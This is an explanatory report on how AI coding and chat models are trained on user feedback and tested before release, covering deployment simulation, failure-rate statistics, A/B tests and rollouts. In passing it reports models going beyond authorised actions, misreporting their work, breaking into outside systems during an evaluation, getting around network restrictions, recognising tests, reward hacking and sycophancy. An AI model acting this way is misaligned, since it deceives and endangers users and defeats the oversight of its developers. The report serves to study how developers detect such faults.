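The argument works best for faults that programmers notice quickly. If Composer deletes the wrong file, the programmer will probably undo the change and complain, and Cursor can turn both reactions into a lower reward. Insecure code is much harder to catch this way.

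Suppose a programmer asks Composer for a search box for customer records. Composer could write a safe version, or a shorter one that lets an attacker read the whole database. Both work when she tries them. Suppose also that programmers keep the shorter version 85% of the time, because it is easier to read, and the safe one 80% of the time. If a kept edit earns +1 and a rejected edit earns −1, the average rewards are 0.7 for the shorter version and 0.6 for the safe one. Training would then favour the insecure version, and this would also improve the persistence rate. The flaw could go undiscovered for months.

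This example is hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that Composer learned to write insecure code in this way. But the behavioural tests that Cursor describes don't include one specifically for security, and a general test of code quality could miss a subtle flaw, or code that works with ten customers but fails with ten thousand. To catch such faults, Cursor would do better to run security scans and stress tests before each release than to rely on users' reactions.

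### Longer tasks slow the cycle

Most Composer sessions were still short in March 2026, so users responded within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. They expect this to make feedback less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging a complete result.

If a task takes six hours and the programmer looks at the result two hours later, her response arrives eight hours after the task began, too late for a five-hour cycle. If Cursor kept to five hours, each batch would over-represent quick tasks, and responses to long ones would arrive after a newer checkpoint had replaced the one that produced the work. To include responses like hers and keep the data on-policy, Cursor would need a cycle of at least eight hours. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was trying to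 shorten its cycle while it worked out stable training settings, but would eventually have to lengthen it as tasks got longer.

Longer tasks also provide fewer rewards for the same amount of data. If sessions grow from 100,000 tokens to a million, 2 billion tokens contain 2,000 sessions instead of 20,000. Each session then has a single reward at the end for hundreds of decisions, so it is hard to tell which of them helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

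For Composer 2.5, Cursor partly addressed this with hints similar to those in OpenClaw-RL. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools, and the correction applies only to that turn. This works well for a mistake the developer can locate, but doesn't help with a bad design decision that nobody has noticed.

A longer cycle would leave more time for testing, but the tests would also need more time. Each CursorBench-3 task fits within a single session. A six-hour task would still take about six hours if the agent worked at the same speed, even if Cursor ran many tasks in parallel. Moving from a five-hour cycle to a twelve-hour one might therefore give Cursor less extra time for evaluation than it seems.

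### Later models and the sale to SpaceX

The published A/B results are for Composer 1.5, but Cursor probably used real-time RL on Composer 2 as well. The technical report for Composer 2, which came out in March 2026, describes further training on code followed by reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. But a couple of weeks after the launch, Cassano's interviewer asked him why Cursor didn't train on its user data. Cassano replied that Cursor was doing that too, and shipping a new version every few hours. He didn't name the model, but Composer 2 was the current one.

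Cursor's launch post for Composer 2.5, released in May, describes the hints and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. It doesn't mention real-time RL, so it's unclear whether Cursor used it for this model.

There is also no clear evidence that Cursor used the method on the Grok models it trained with SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI. The first was Grok 4.5, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes supervised fine-tuning on examples generated by Grok 4.5, followed by reinforcement learning on a range of tasks. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) says that the company used "human and synthetic reward signals". The human signals could include reactions from Cursor's users, or they could equally be ratings from paid annotators. The card also reports results for a "final deployed checkpoint",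 which would be an odd term for a model that changed every few hours. Cursor's *Grok 4.7 の紹介* says that the reinforcement learning run for Grok 4.7 gave more weight to problems that take many hours. If Cursor used real-time RL on such tasks, user feedback would arrive slowly.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) promised more capable models at lower cost but did not mention real-time RL or how it would handle user data. Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reports that the companies have since combined their product and model teams. Cursor took the name Grok Build on November 30. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that users can still choose models from other companies. Sessions with those models would provide no on-policy data for Composer or Grok.

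It is therefore unclear whether the five-hour cycle is still running for any model. SpaceX's computing power could speed up training and allow more tests in parallel, but would not make programmers respond sooner.

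## Testing a new version before users see it

Cursor has to test each Composer checkpoint within a few hours, while Meta had three to six weeks for each version of its character model. The time available limits which tests a developer can run. Some tests are automatic and can finish in minutes, while others require people to spend time using the new version. Those people can find faults that nobody has written a test for.

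### From automatic checks to outside testers

The cheapest test is an automated regression suite, a fixed set of tasks with answers that a program can check. For a code editor, the suite might have the candidate complete 2,000 functions and then run each one. This is a good way to find declines in ability, such as the drop in Meta's programming scores, but it can't measure whether an explanation is condescending. Adding computers shortens the run, but it still takes at least as long as the slowest task. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* estimates that the model, the company's most advanced in September 2026, needs about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Even with every task running in parallel, that would take up almost half of a 1.5-hour Tab cycle.

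Developers can have a second model grade open-ended answers and a third play the user, which lets them test whole conversations. For example, they can check whether a chatbot gradually gives in to someone who insists on a false belief. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, lists mental-health tests with adversarial simulated users. But the grader may make the same mistakes as the model it grades, and Li and colleagues found that simulated users give better feedback than real ones. The turns also have to happen in order, so a 40-turn conversation at 30 seconds per turn takes 20 minutes no matter how many computers are used.

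Replaying stored requests from real users takes more work than using written tests, because the developer has to remove personal details and grade a very large number of answers. But it can reveal faults in ordinary use that test writers would not have thought of.

Safety tests concentrate on rare but dangerous requests. These include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file that an agent reads. OpenAI takes some of its hardest requests from real traffic and others from human testers. Because these prompts are deliberately unusual, the results don't show how often the model will fail in normal use.

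Experts who try out a new model can notice that something is wrong before anyone knows what to measure. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks" and says its experts spend significant time with each new model, but it doesn't say how many hours. A few experts can try only a small range of uses, and they may not resemble ordinary users. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) thinks staff at leading AI companies often use clever prompts or special model versions, which makes it harder for them to see what the average person sees.

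External red teaming is usually the hardest test to fit into a short cycle, because outsiders need access to a nearly finished model and time to attack it. A team that releases a checkpoint every five hours could therefore have outsiders test only an occasional one. If the developer changes the weights again after such a test, the results describe a slightly different model from the one users get. External red teaming is valuable mainly because outsiders bring different methods. For example, the blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's own tests of biological risks showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements.

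### What could stop a launch at OpenAI

In May 2025, OpenAI was unusually open about how its tests affected launch decisions. It used offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality to estimate how useful a model would be. The safety tests that could block a launch were mainly those for malicious use. No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but didn't make clear whether a bad result would have blocked a launch. It red-teamed only frontier models and risky new products, and checked only potentially frontier models for severe risks such as bioweapons, so a routine update could reach users without either.

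Some expert testers thought the April 2025 update to GPT-4o felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the measured results were good. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and argues that having so many measurements can lead a developer to think they cover everything. That seems right, because even a hundred good scores on other qualities are very weak evidence about a quality that none of them measures.

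OpenAI often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it. Ten changes can interact in 45 pairs, so separate tests are a poor substitute for thoroughly testing the combined model.

After the April failure, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions, and even if A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional early-access phase for some updates.

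By late 2026, OpenAI was publishing safety reports for smaller updates as well as big launches. The GPT-6 Astra system card covers deception towards users, obedience to restrictions and hallucinations in cases that users had flagged, along with evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Two OpenAI reports from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list many of the same tests for an incremental update and a variant model. This is a clear improvement in disclosure, but publishing a test doesn't necessarily mean that failing it would block a release.

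### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has also started to use a method called deployment simulation, which tests a candidate on a representative sample of recent traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works. (Williams also led the earlier study of manipulation with simulated users.)

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to check the sums in a household budget. The system keeps the conversation up to that request, deletes GPT-5.2's reply, and has the candidate, GPT-5.4, write a new one. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in a large sample of such replies. Model graders then label the replies for known kinds, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. If 20 of 100,000 replies contain a fault, the forecast for that fault is 20 per 100,000. After release, the researchers run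 the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

Williams and colleagues tested deployment simulation on three model releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI uses for launch decisions and which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

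This is less useful before a launch than it sounds, because nobody knows yet which rates will change that much. Across all 27 changes the paper uses to compare the two methods, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. That lead is much smaller, but the 27 include tiny changes, whose direction hardly matters.

The forecasts of actual rates were fairly good. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a fault that occurs 10 times per 100,000 messages would be forecast at about 7 or 15. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about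 21 times the forecast.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could probably make the method much more reliable.

The assumption that every rate will stay the same is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation beat it in 11 of 20 categories but was not better on average. One reason is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories.

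The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence a little. The researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the system and registered new forecasts on April 20, before looking at the outcomes. The main results use the later forecasts. Only the earlier forecasts could have informed the launch, and they did not clearly beat either Challenging Prompts or the assumption of no change.

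A more convincing advantage is that replayed conversations don't look like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for traditional evaluations.

Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files and websites that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, its imitation was realistic enough that a model asked to pick out the real session was right only about half the time.

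### What old conversations leave out

Replay can't cover uses that don't exist yet. If a new version can book flights for the first time, the logs will contain few such requests and no examples of users correcting a booking. People also change what they ask for as a model improves. A programmer who used to request single functions may start handing over whole projects. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

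The method also simulates only one reply at a time. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates, but it might for products in which problems build up slowly, such as Meta's characters.

The main ChatGPT tests excluded Enterprise and API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. GitHub excludes similar groups from training. If a developer trains and tests only on data from users whose data it may use, it could neglect other users in training and then fail to notice. It would need separate tests for those users, perhaps with volunteers from large organisations.

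Developers that train on logged conversations also have to keep some of them out of training. Otherwise the new version may do well on replayed prompts because it has already learned from them. Holding out all of a user's conversations is safer than holding out single messages, since the same person often asks similar questions.

Outsiders can use public logs instead of private ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to give a rough warning but not to detect a small regression.

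### How rare a failure a test can detect

Suppose a developer tests a candidate on 1,000 independent prompts, randomly sampled from real traffic, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

So the test is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. For large samples, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. The last column of the table below applies the bound to the 400 million daily requests Cursor reported for Tab.

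| Prompts with no failures | Upper 95% bound | Failures per day at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.2 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 120,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 12,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 1,200 |

A fault that affects 1 in 100,000 requests would occur 4,000 times a day at Tab's volume. A test with 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of producing it, and the developer would need about 300,000 prompts to raise that chance to 95%.

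One example may not be enough for anyone to notice a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 sampled messages. For them to be confident of seeing it that often, it would have to occur in at least 1 in 35,000 messages. At Tab's volume, a fault at that rate would occur more than 11,000 times a day.

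Regressions are even harder to detect because the developer has to compare two rates. If a fault's rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000, a test needs roughly 2.4 million prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

These figures also assume a perfect grader. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean results doubles to 0.6%. If it wrongly flags 1 reply in 1,000, a test of 300,000 prompts would produce about 300 false alarms alongside about three real failures.

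Developers can find a rare fault with far fewer tests if they know which kinds of requests trigger it. Suppose the same fault, at 1 in 100,000 requests overall, occurs only in questions about medication doses, which make up 1% of traffic. It then affects 1 in 1,000 of those questions, so testing 3,000 of them gives a 95% chance of finding it. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, over-sampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimated rate to account for the over-sampling. But this helps only with risks that someone has thought of. If a catastrophic failure that no one anticipated occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million random replays have only about a 10% chance of including it.

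### When the same tests choose every version

A test also becomes less informative when a developer uses it repeatedly to choose between checkpoints. Suppose a team trains 20 candidates that would each pass 80% of tasks overall. On a suite of 400 tasks, chance typically moves each score by about 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 83.7% on average. The team would choose that candidate and believe it had gained nearly 4 points, but the model would still pass only about 80% of new tasks.

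Real checkpoints are similar to one another, so they tend to get the same questions right by luck, and the effect is usually smaller. But a five-hour cycle produces more than thirty candidates a week.

Blocking tests are also more likely to let a faulty checkpoint through when a team tests many of them. If each faulty checkpoint has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the team independently tests 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

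Apart from luck, test scores can mislead because developers look at failed tests and change the training data to fix them. This is sensible, but the score may then improve more than behaviour in general does. Lambert blames the GPT-4o failure partly on OpenAI making its training more complicated faster than it expanded its tests.

A suite can also fail to show differences between versions because they all pass. In Challenging Prompts, the unsafe rate for extremist content was 0.0% for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Across these versions, the rate in real traffic went from 0.1 per 100,000 messages to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. These are three of the six large changes that the test predicted incorrectly. The prompts may have become too easy or may never have been hard enough.

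The best remedy is probably to keep a second set of tests that the team saves for rare uses, such as the final choice between two candidates. In the example with 20 equal models, the team would see from the second set that the apparent gain was mostly luck. The second set would lose value too if the team used it every five hours. Sampling new conversations for each round also helps, but the candidate can still learn to satisfy the graders if they stay the same.

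Another option is to write some tests after training has finished, so that they can't have influenced it. In September 2026, OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built this way. The company had also built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that July. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. If 0% meant none of 100 attempts, though, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. OpenAI also warns in the revised card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

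### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

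GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas. The model had also become less likely to give up on a hard task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain called these qualities difficult to balance. Persistence makes an agent more useful when it finds a permitted way past an obstacle, but more dangerous if it finds an unauthorised one. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks could reward unauthorised solutions as well as permitted ones.

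OpenAI had paused some work on its most capable models a few days earlier, after an agent in training got around network restrictions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the agent was not Astra, so OpenAI appears to have shelved Astra because of the model's own test results. OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model from the same family, by September 29, according to Wheatley's (2026) *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*.

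This is good evidence that OpenAI kept at least part of its 2025 promise, since deception and overstepping were among its reasons for stopping a major launch. But it is one case, and the company did not publish the scores or the threshold. It also had time to investigate the regression, which a team releasing every few hours would not have.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, fifty days after the announcement. In the meantime, it had resumed training its most capable models with their internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi, reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Testing also showed that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI adjusted when it refuses high-risk requests.

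However, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A similar fault had helped stop the release of GPT-6.1, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The problem may have been milder this time, but OpenAI published no threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and thezvi argues that this makes similar scores less reassuring than they used to be.

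## A/B tests and staged rollouts

A new version can pass every offline test and still annoy users. An A/B test estimates how the new version changes what users do, and a staged rollout limits the damage from faults the tests missed.

### Setting up the test

The team first chooses a primary metric, the result it most wants to improve, and guardrail metrics, which must not get worse. For a code editor, the primary metric might be how much suggested code programmers keep, and the guardrails might be delay, errors and dismissed suggestions. The team should write these down before the test. If it tracks 20 metrics and the versions are the same, on average one metric will look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A team that chooses its primary metric after the test can pick that one and call the test a success.

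Guardrail metrics can reveal the drawbacks of a change that brings real gains. Microsoft, for example, tested a Copilot feature that suggests edits far from the cursor. @IT's *リファクタリングの修正漏れを防ぐ VS Codeの編集提案機能「NES」拡張* (2026) reports that programmers wrote 23% more code through edit suggestions, but rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. Microsoft then trained the model to predict where programmers moved their cursors, and rejections fell.

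Next, the team assigns users at random and keeps each person in the same group for the whole test. Without random assignment, anything else that changed could explain the result. The database company Snowflake reports in *Building a Snowflake-Native SQL Autocomplete Model* that acceptance rose from 17.80% with its old model to 26.35% with its new one, measured over "comparable seven-day windows". If those were different weeks, a holiday or a change to the editor could have affected the comparison. Such a large rise probably reflects a better model, but a half-point rise measured this way would be very weak evidence of one.

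The team should also check that the groups are the size it intended. If it splits 100,000 users evenly and the logs contain 52,000 in one group, that count is about 13 standard deviations from an even split. The new version may be crashing before recording anything, in which case the logs omit the users it served worst.

### How many observations a test needs

For a metric that is a rate, such as the share of edits that persist, a common rule of thumb for the number of observations in each group is

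$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the average rate across the two groups, $d$ is the difference the team wants to detect, and $n$ is the size of each group. A test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of $d$ at the 5% significance level, which requires $d$ to be about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$, so $n$ has to be about $2 \times 2.8^2 \times p(1-p)/d^2$, or roughly $16p(1-p)/d^2$.

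Cursor reported that Composer's edits persisted 2.28% more often. If half of all edits persisted before, a relative rise of 2.28% is 1.14 percentage points, so $d$ is 0.0114 and each group needs about 31,000 observations. Suppose a new version also raises the rate of some harm, such as deleting the wrong file, from 1 to 2 in 10,000 sessions. The average rate is 0.00015 and $d$ is 0.0001, so each group needs about 240,000 observations. Detecting a doubling of this harm therefore takes nearly eight times as many observations as detecting the small improvement in edits.

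The formula assumes that observations are independent, but one programmer's responses to different suggestions are correlated. If each programmer contributes $m$ suggestions and the correlation between her responses is $\rho$, the team needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many observations. With 100 suggestions per programmer and a correlation of 0.05, that is about six times as many, so a test that would need 31,000 independent observations needs roughly 184,000 suggestions from 1,840 programmers.

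The team then sets a fixed length for the test, preferably in whole weeks, and reads the result at the end. It can still stop the test early if a guardrail metric shows serious harm.

### Widening the release

If the result is good, the team might give the new version to 1% of users for a day, 10% for two days, half for a week and then everyone. The team sets stopping rules for each stage in advance, such as returning everyone to the old version if more than 0.5% of sessions end in an error. Software should enforce the urgent rules, because a fault may appear at night.

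Suppose a product has a million sessions a day and the new version corrupts a file in 1 session out of 50. Releasing it to everyone would corrupt files in 20,000 sessions on the first day. Releasing it to 1% of sessions would corrupt files in 200, or fewer if a stopping rule ended the rollout within hours.

The small stage is much less useful for detecting rare harms. With 10,000 sessions a day, a harm that rises from 1 to 2 in every 10,000 produces about two cases a day instead of one. The other 99% of users form such a large comparison group that the small group needs roughly half as many sessions, but the test would still take about 12 days.

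Data from a rollout can also mislead because the share of users on each version changes over time. Suppose an editor makes a million suggestions on Friday and another million on Saturday, when people accept fewer of them:

| Day | Share on new version | Old version's acceptance | New version's acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 1% | 30% | 31% |
| Saturday | 50% | 20% | 21% |
| Both days combined | 25.5% | 26.6% | 21.2% |

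The new version is better on each day but looks much worse overall because almost all of its suggestions came on Saturday. The team should compare the versions within each day, or keep each version's share of traffic constant for a full week, as Meta does in its seven-day tests.

### GitHub Copilot's three stages of testing

GitHub has described these methods for two custom models, one that completes code at the cursor and one that suggests the next edit. According to *The road to better completions* (2025), GitHub tests a candidate completion model offline by having it fill in code from public and internal repositories, then checking whether the result builds and passes its tests. A separate model scores quality, relevance and helpfulness, because code that runs isn't always what programmers want. Internal developers and partners then compare models in their daily work, and experts in particular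 programming languages review the results.

The last stage is an A/B test, and GitHub says it ships a model only if the improvements are statistically significant. It reports that programmers accepted the new model's suggestions 12% more often and kept 20% more characters, and that latency was 35% lower. The post gives no margins of error.

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour short, simple suggestions. Suppose one model makes 100 suggestions of 10 characters each and programmers accept 40, while another makes 100 suggestions of 80 characters each and they accept 25. The first has the better acceptance rate but supplies only 400 characters, while the second supplies 2,000. Even if programmers soon delete a quarter of those, 1,500 remain. GitHub therefore began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well.

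The count of retained characters has the opposite bias, since a model can raise it by writing more than it needs to. During reinforcement learning, an early version of GitHub's completion model learned to pad its completions with comments, and GitHub had to penalise unnecessary comments. Any such comments that programmers left in place would also raise the count of retained characters.

GitHub published A/B results for three releases of the next-edit model in 2025, each compared with the version then in service. The last column below is the product of the first two changes and assumes GitHub calculates acceptance as a share of suggestions shown.

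| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Implied accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

November's model raised the acceptance rate most, but programmers probably accepted slightly fewer suggestions than before. As with Cursor's Tab, most of the gain came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which is an improvement for people who had complained about interruptions. April's model probably improved useful suggestions more, although it raised the acceptance rate least.

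### One model in place of three

By 2026, Copilot was using separate models for completions, nearby edits and distant edits, and Microsoft set out to replace them with one. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the project and gives much more detail, including confidence intervals, than GitHub's earlier posts. The team first combined the two edit models, then added completions.

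Most of the team's A/B tests ran for at least seven days. Some ran for 14, and the shortest ran for five. In each test, the team took a small random sample of eligible users and divided them equally between the versions. In the second of four rounds, two candidates met all the numerical criteria. But people who tried them by hand found that they made suggestions too often, duplicated code and put new lines in the wrong place, for example adding a password field before the email field when the programmer was adding it after. The team used such failures to build 19 test cases, which it now runs on a checkpoint every 100 training steps. Only promising checkpoints go on to larger benchmarks, internal use and finally an A/B test.

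The combined edit model reduced the time before a suggestion appeared by 6.8%, plus or minus 2.0%. The team wanted it to match the old system on other measures, and reports no statistically significant regression. But dismissed suggestions per user rose by 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% fall to a 35% rise. The test was too small to tell whether the model did no harm on this measure or annoyed users considerably more. The team shipped the model, although it acknowledges that a lack of significance doesn't establish equivalence and says it delays a release when the results are too uncertain to rule out regressions.

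A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable worsening in advance and require the whole confidence interval to stay below it. If the limit were a 5% rise in dismissals, a model with no real effect would need an interval no wider than about ±5% to pass. That would take roughly 15 times as many users, because the interval narrows with the square root of the number of users.

In VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026), the final model, which also handles completions, had 10% fewer dismissals than the intermediate system. This result is not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In a separate test with the model unchanged, dismissals fell by 22% when the editor stopped bringing back suggestions that the programmer had ignored. The final release included that change, so much of the 10% drop may be due to the editor rather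 than the model. The team didn't compare the final system with the original three models, so it is unclear whether programmers now dismiss more or fewer suggestions than before the project. Paid Copilot users can now use the new model in VS Code.

### Whether customers' interactions trained these models

In 2025, GitHub used customers' behaviour to choose between models, but apparently not to train them. It trained the completion model on nearly 10 million public and internal repositories and on synthetic examples, and it trained the next-edit model on internal volunteers' sessions. In March 2026, GitHub said it had built its initial models with public data and hand-crafted samples, and had later added Microsoft employees' interactions.

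The policy that took effect in April 2026 also lets GitHub train on individual customers' interactions unless they opt out. If a customer opts out later, GitHub stops collecting their data for training, but that would not undo earlier training.

It is unclear whether Microsoft's team used this permission for the unified model. The team trained the model partly on recorded editing sessions. They also adjusted the model that grades its suggestions to better match programmers' decisions to accept or reject earlier ones, so deployment signals influenced the reward indirectly. In describing the data, the team doesn't say whether those programmers were employees or customers.

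### What a larger sample can't fix

Adding users to an A/B test reduces random error, but it doesn't show how behavior will change after the test ends. People may accept a new kind of suggestion at first because they are curious. If acceptance rises by 6% in the first week and returns to normal by the fourth, a seven-day test with ten million users will measure the 6% rise precisely but miss the later decline. A short test can also underestimate the benefit of a better tool if people need several weeks to learn how to use it.

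Behaviour also varies over the week. A test from Monday to Friday misses people who program mainly at weekends, and who may work on different kinds of projects. Running the test for full weeks fixes this, but it doesn't remove the effect of a holiday or the end of a financial quarter.

Some harms take much longer to appear. Microsoft's team counts how many characters of a suggestion remain 30 seconds and five minutes after a programmer accepts it. A function that she deletes ten minutes later, after running her tests, still counts as retained at both times. A security flaw that someone discovers six months later would not show up in the test either. Tracking a random sample of accepted code for months would help, but the results would arrive too late for the release decision.

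Another problem is that checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false result. If two versions are equally good, but the team checks every day for a week and stops as soon as it sees a significant difference, that chance is about 17% instead of 5%. Some statistical methods allow daily checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. Testing many candidates also raises the chance of a false result. Microsoft's team ran 14 candidates through A/B tests in the first phase alone, without adjusting for the number of candidates. If all 14 had been no better than the old system and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one looking significantly better on any given metric would have been about 30%.

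The average can also hide opposite effects on different people. If a new version pleases half of its users and irritates the other half equally, the average effect is zero, and more data helps only if the team looks at the groups separately. Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026), in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness*, report that some programmers wanted fewer suggestions and others wanted more, so Copilot now lets people choose how readily it offers suggestions.

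The most serious failure occurs when a fault improves the metric. If people like a chatbot's flattery, a larger test will only provide stronger evidence that they like it. OpenAI had favourable A/B results for the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. A team can guard against this only by measuring something else, such as factual accuracy or whether the chatbot corrects users' mistakes.

### Testing when a new version ships every five hours

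A team that releases a checkpoint every five hours ships about 34 during a seven-day test, so it can't hold each one back for a test and still train on fresh responses. Overlapping the tests would leave each of the 34 candidates and the control group with less than 3% of users, and every checkpoint would still reach everyone else a week late. Reading the results also takes time. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) states that an experienced engineer often needs several hours to analyse a typical experiment on a recommendation system and choose the next settings.

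The difference between consecutive checkpoints is also usually too small to measure. Suppose the 2.28% improvement in the earlier example came from 34 updates that contributed equally. Each update's effect would be 34 times smaller than the total, so testing one update would take about 34², or 1,156, times as many observations, roughly 36 million in each group.

A better use of A/B testing is to compare training methods. The team could divide users at random into two streams, each with its own model that it updates every five hours, change the reward in only one stream, and compare the two after two weeks. Each model should train only on data from its own users, because otherwise it would train partly on users' responses to the other model. Splitting the data this way halves the amount for each update, which is a real drawback when one update needs billions of tokens. The result would be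 good evidence about the new reward, but any one checkpoint could still be bad.

The team can also test a week's updates as a batch. It might keep a random 5% of users on Monday's checkpoint while everyone else receives the updates, then compare the two groups over the following week. Because the updated group is so large, the held-back group needs only about 16,000 independent observations to detect the 2.28% improvement.

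This comparison can reveal slow decline that tests of individual updates would miss. If each update lowers the persistence rate by 0.1% in relative terms, no practical test would detect the change, but after 34 updates the rate is 3.3% lower. Any team that updates this often should probably keep a comparison group. Keeping one has few drawbacks, although the people in it have to wait for improvements.

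Results from the held-back group arrive only after most users have received all 34 checkpoints, so they can't replace checks on each one. A five-hour cycle leaves time for a very short first stage, but that would catch only common faults. In a product with a million sessions a day, giving a checkpoint to 1% of users for half an hour covers about 208 sessions. A fault that affects 1 session in 50 would appear about four times. A fault that affects 1 in 1,000 would have only a 19% chance of appearing.

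## Noticing a bad update and rolling it back

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in offline tests and an A/B test, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### Five days in April

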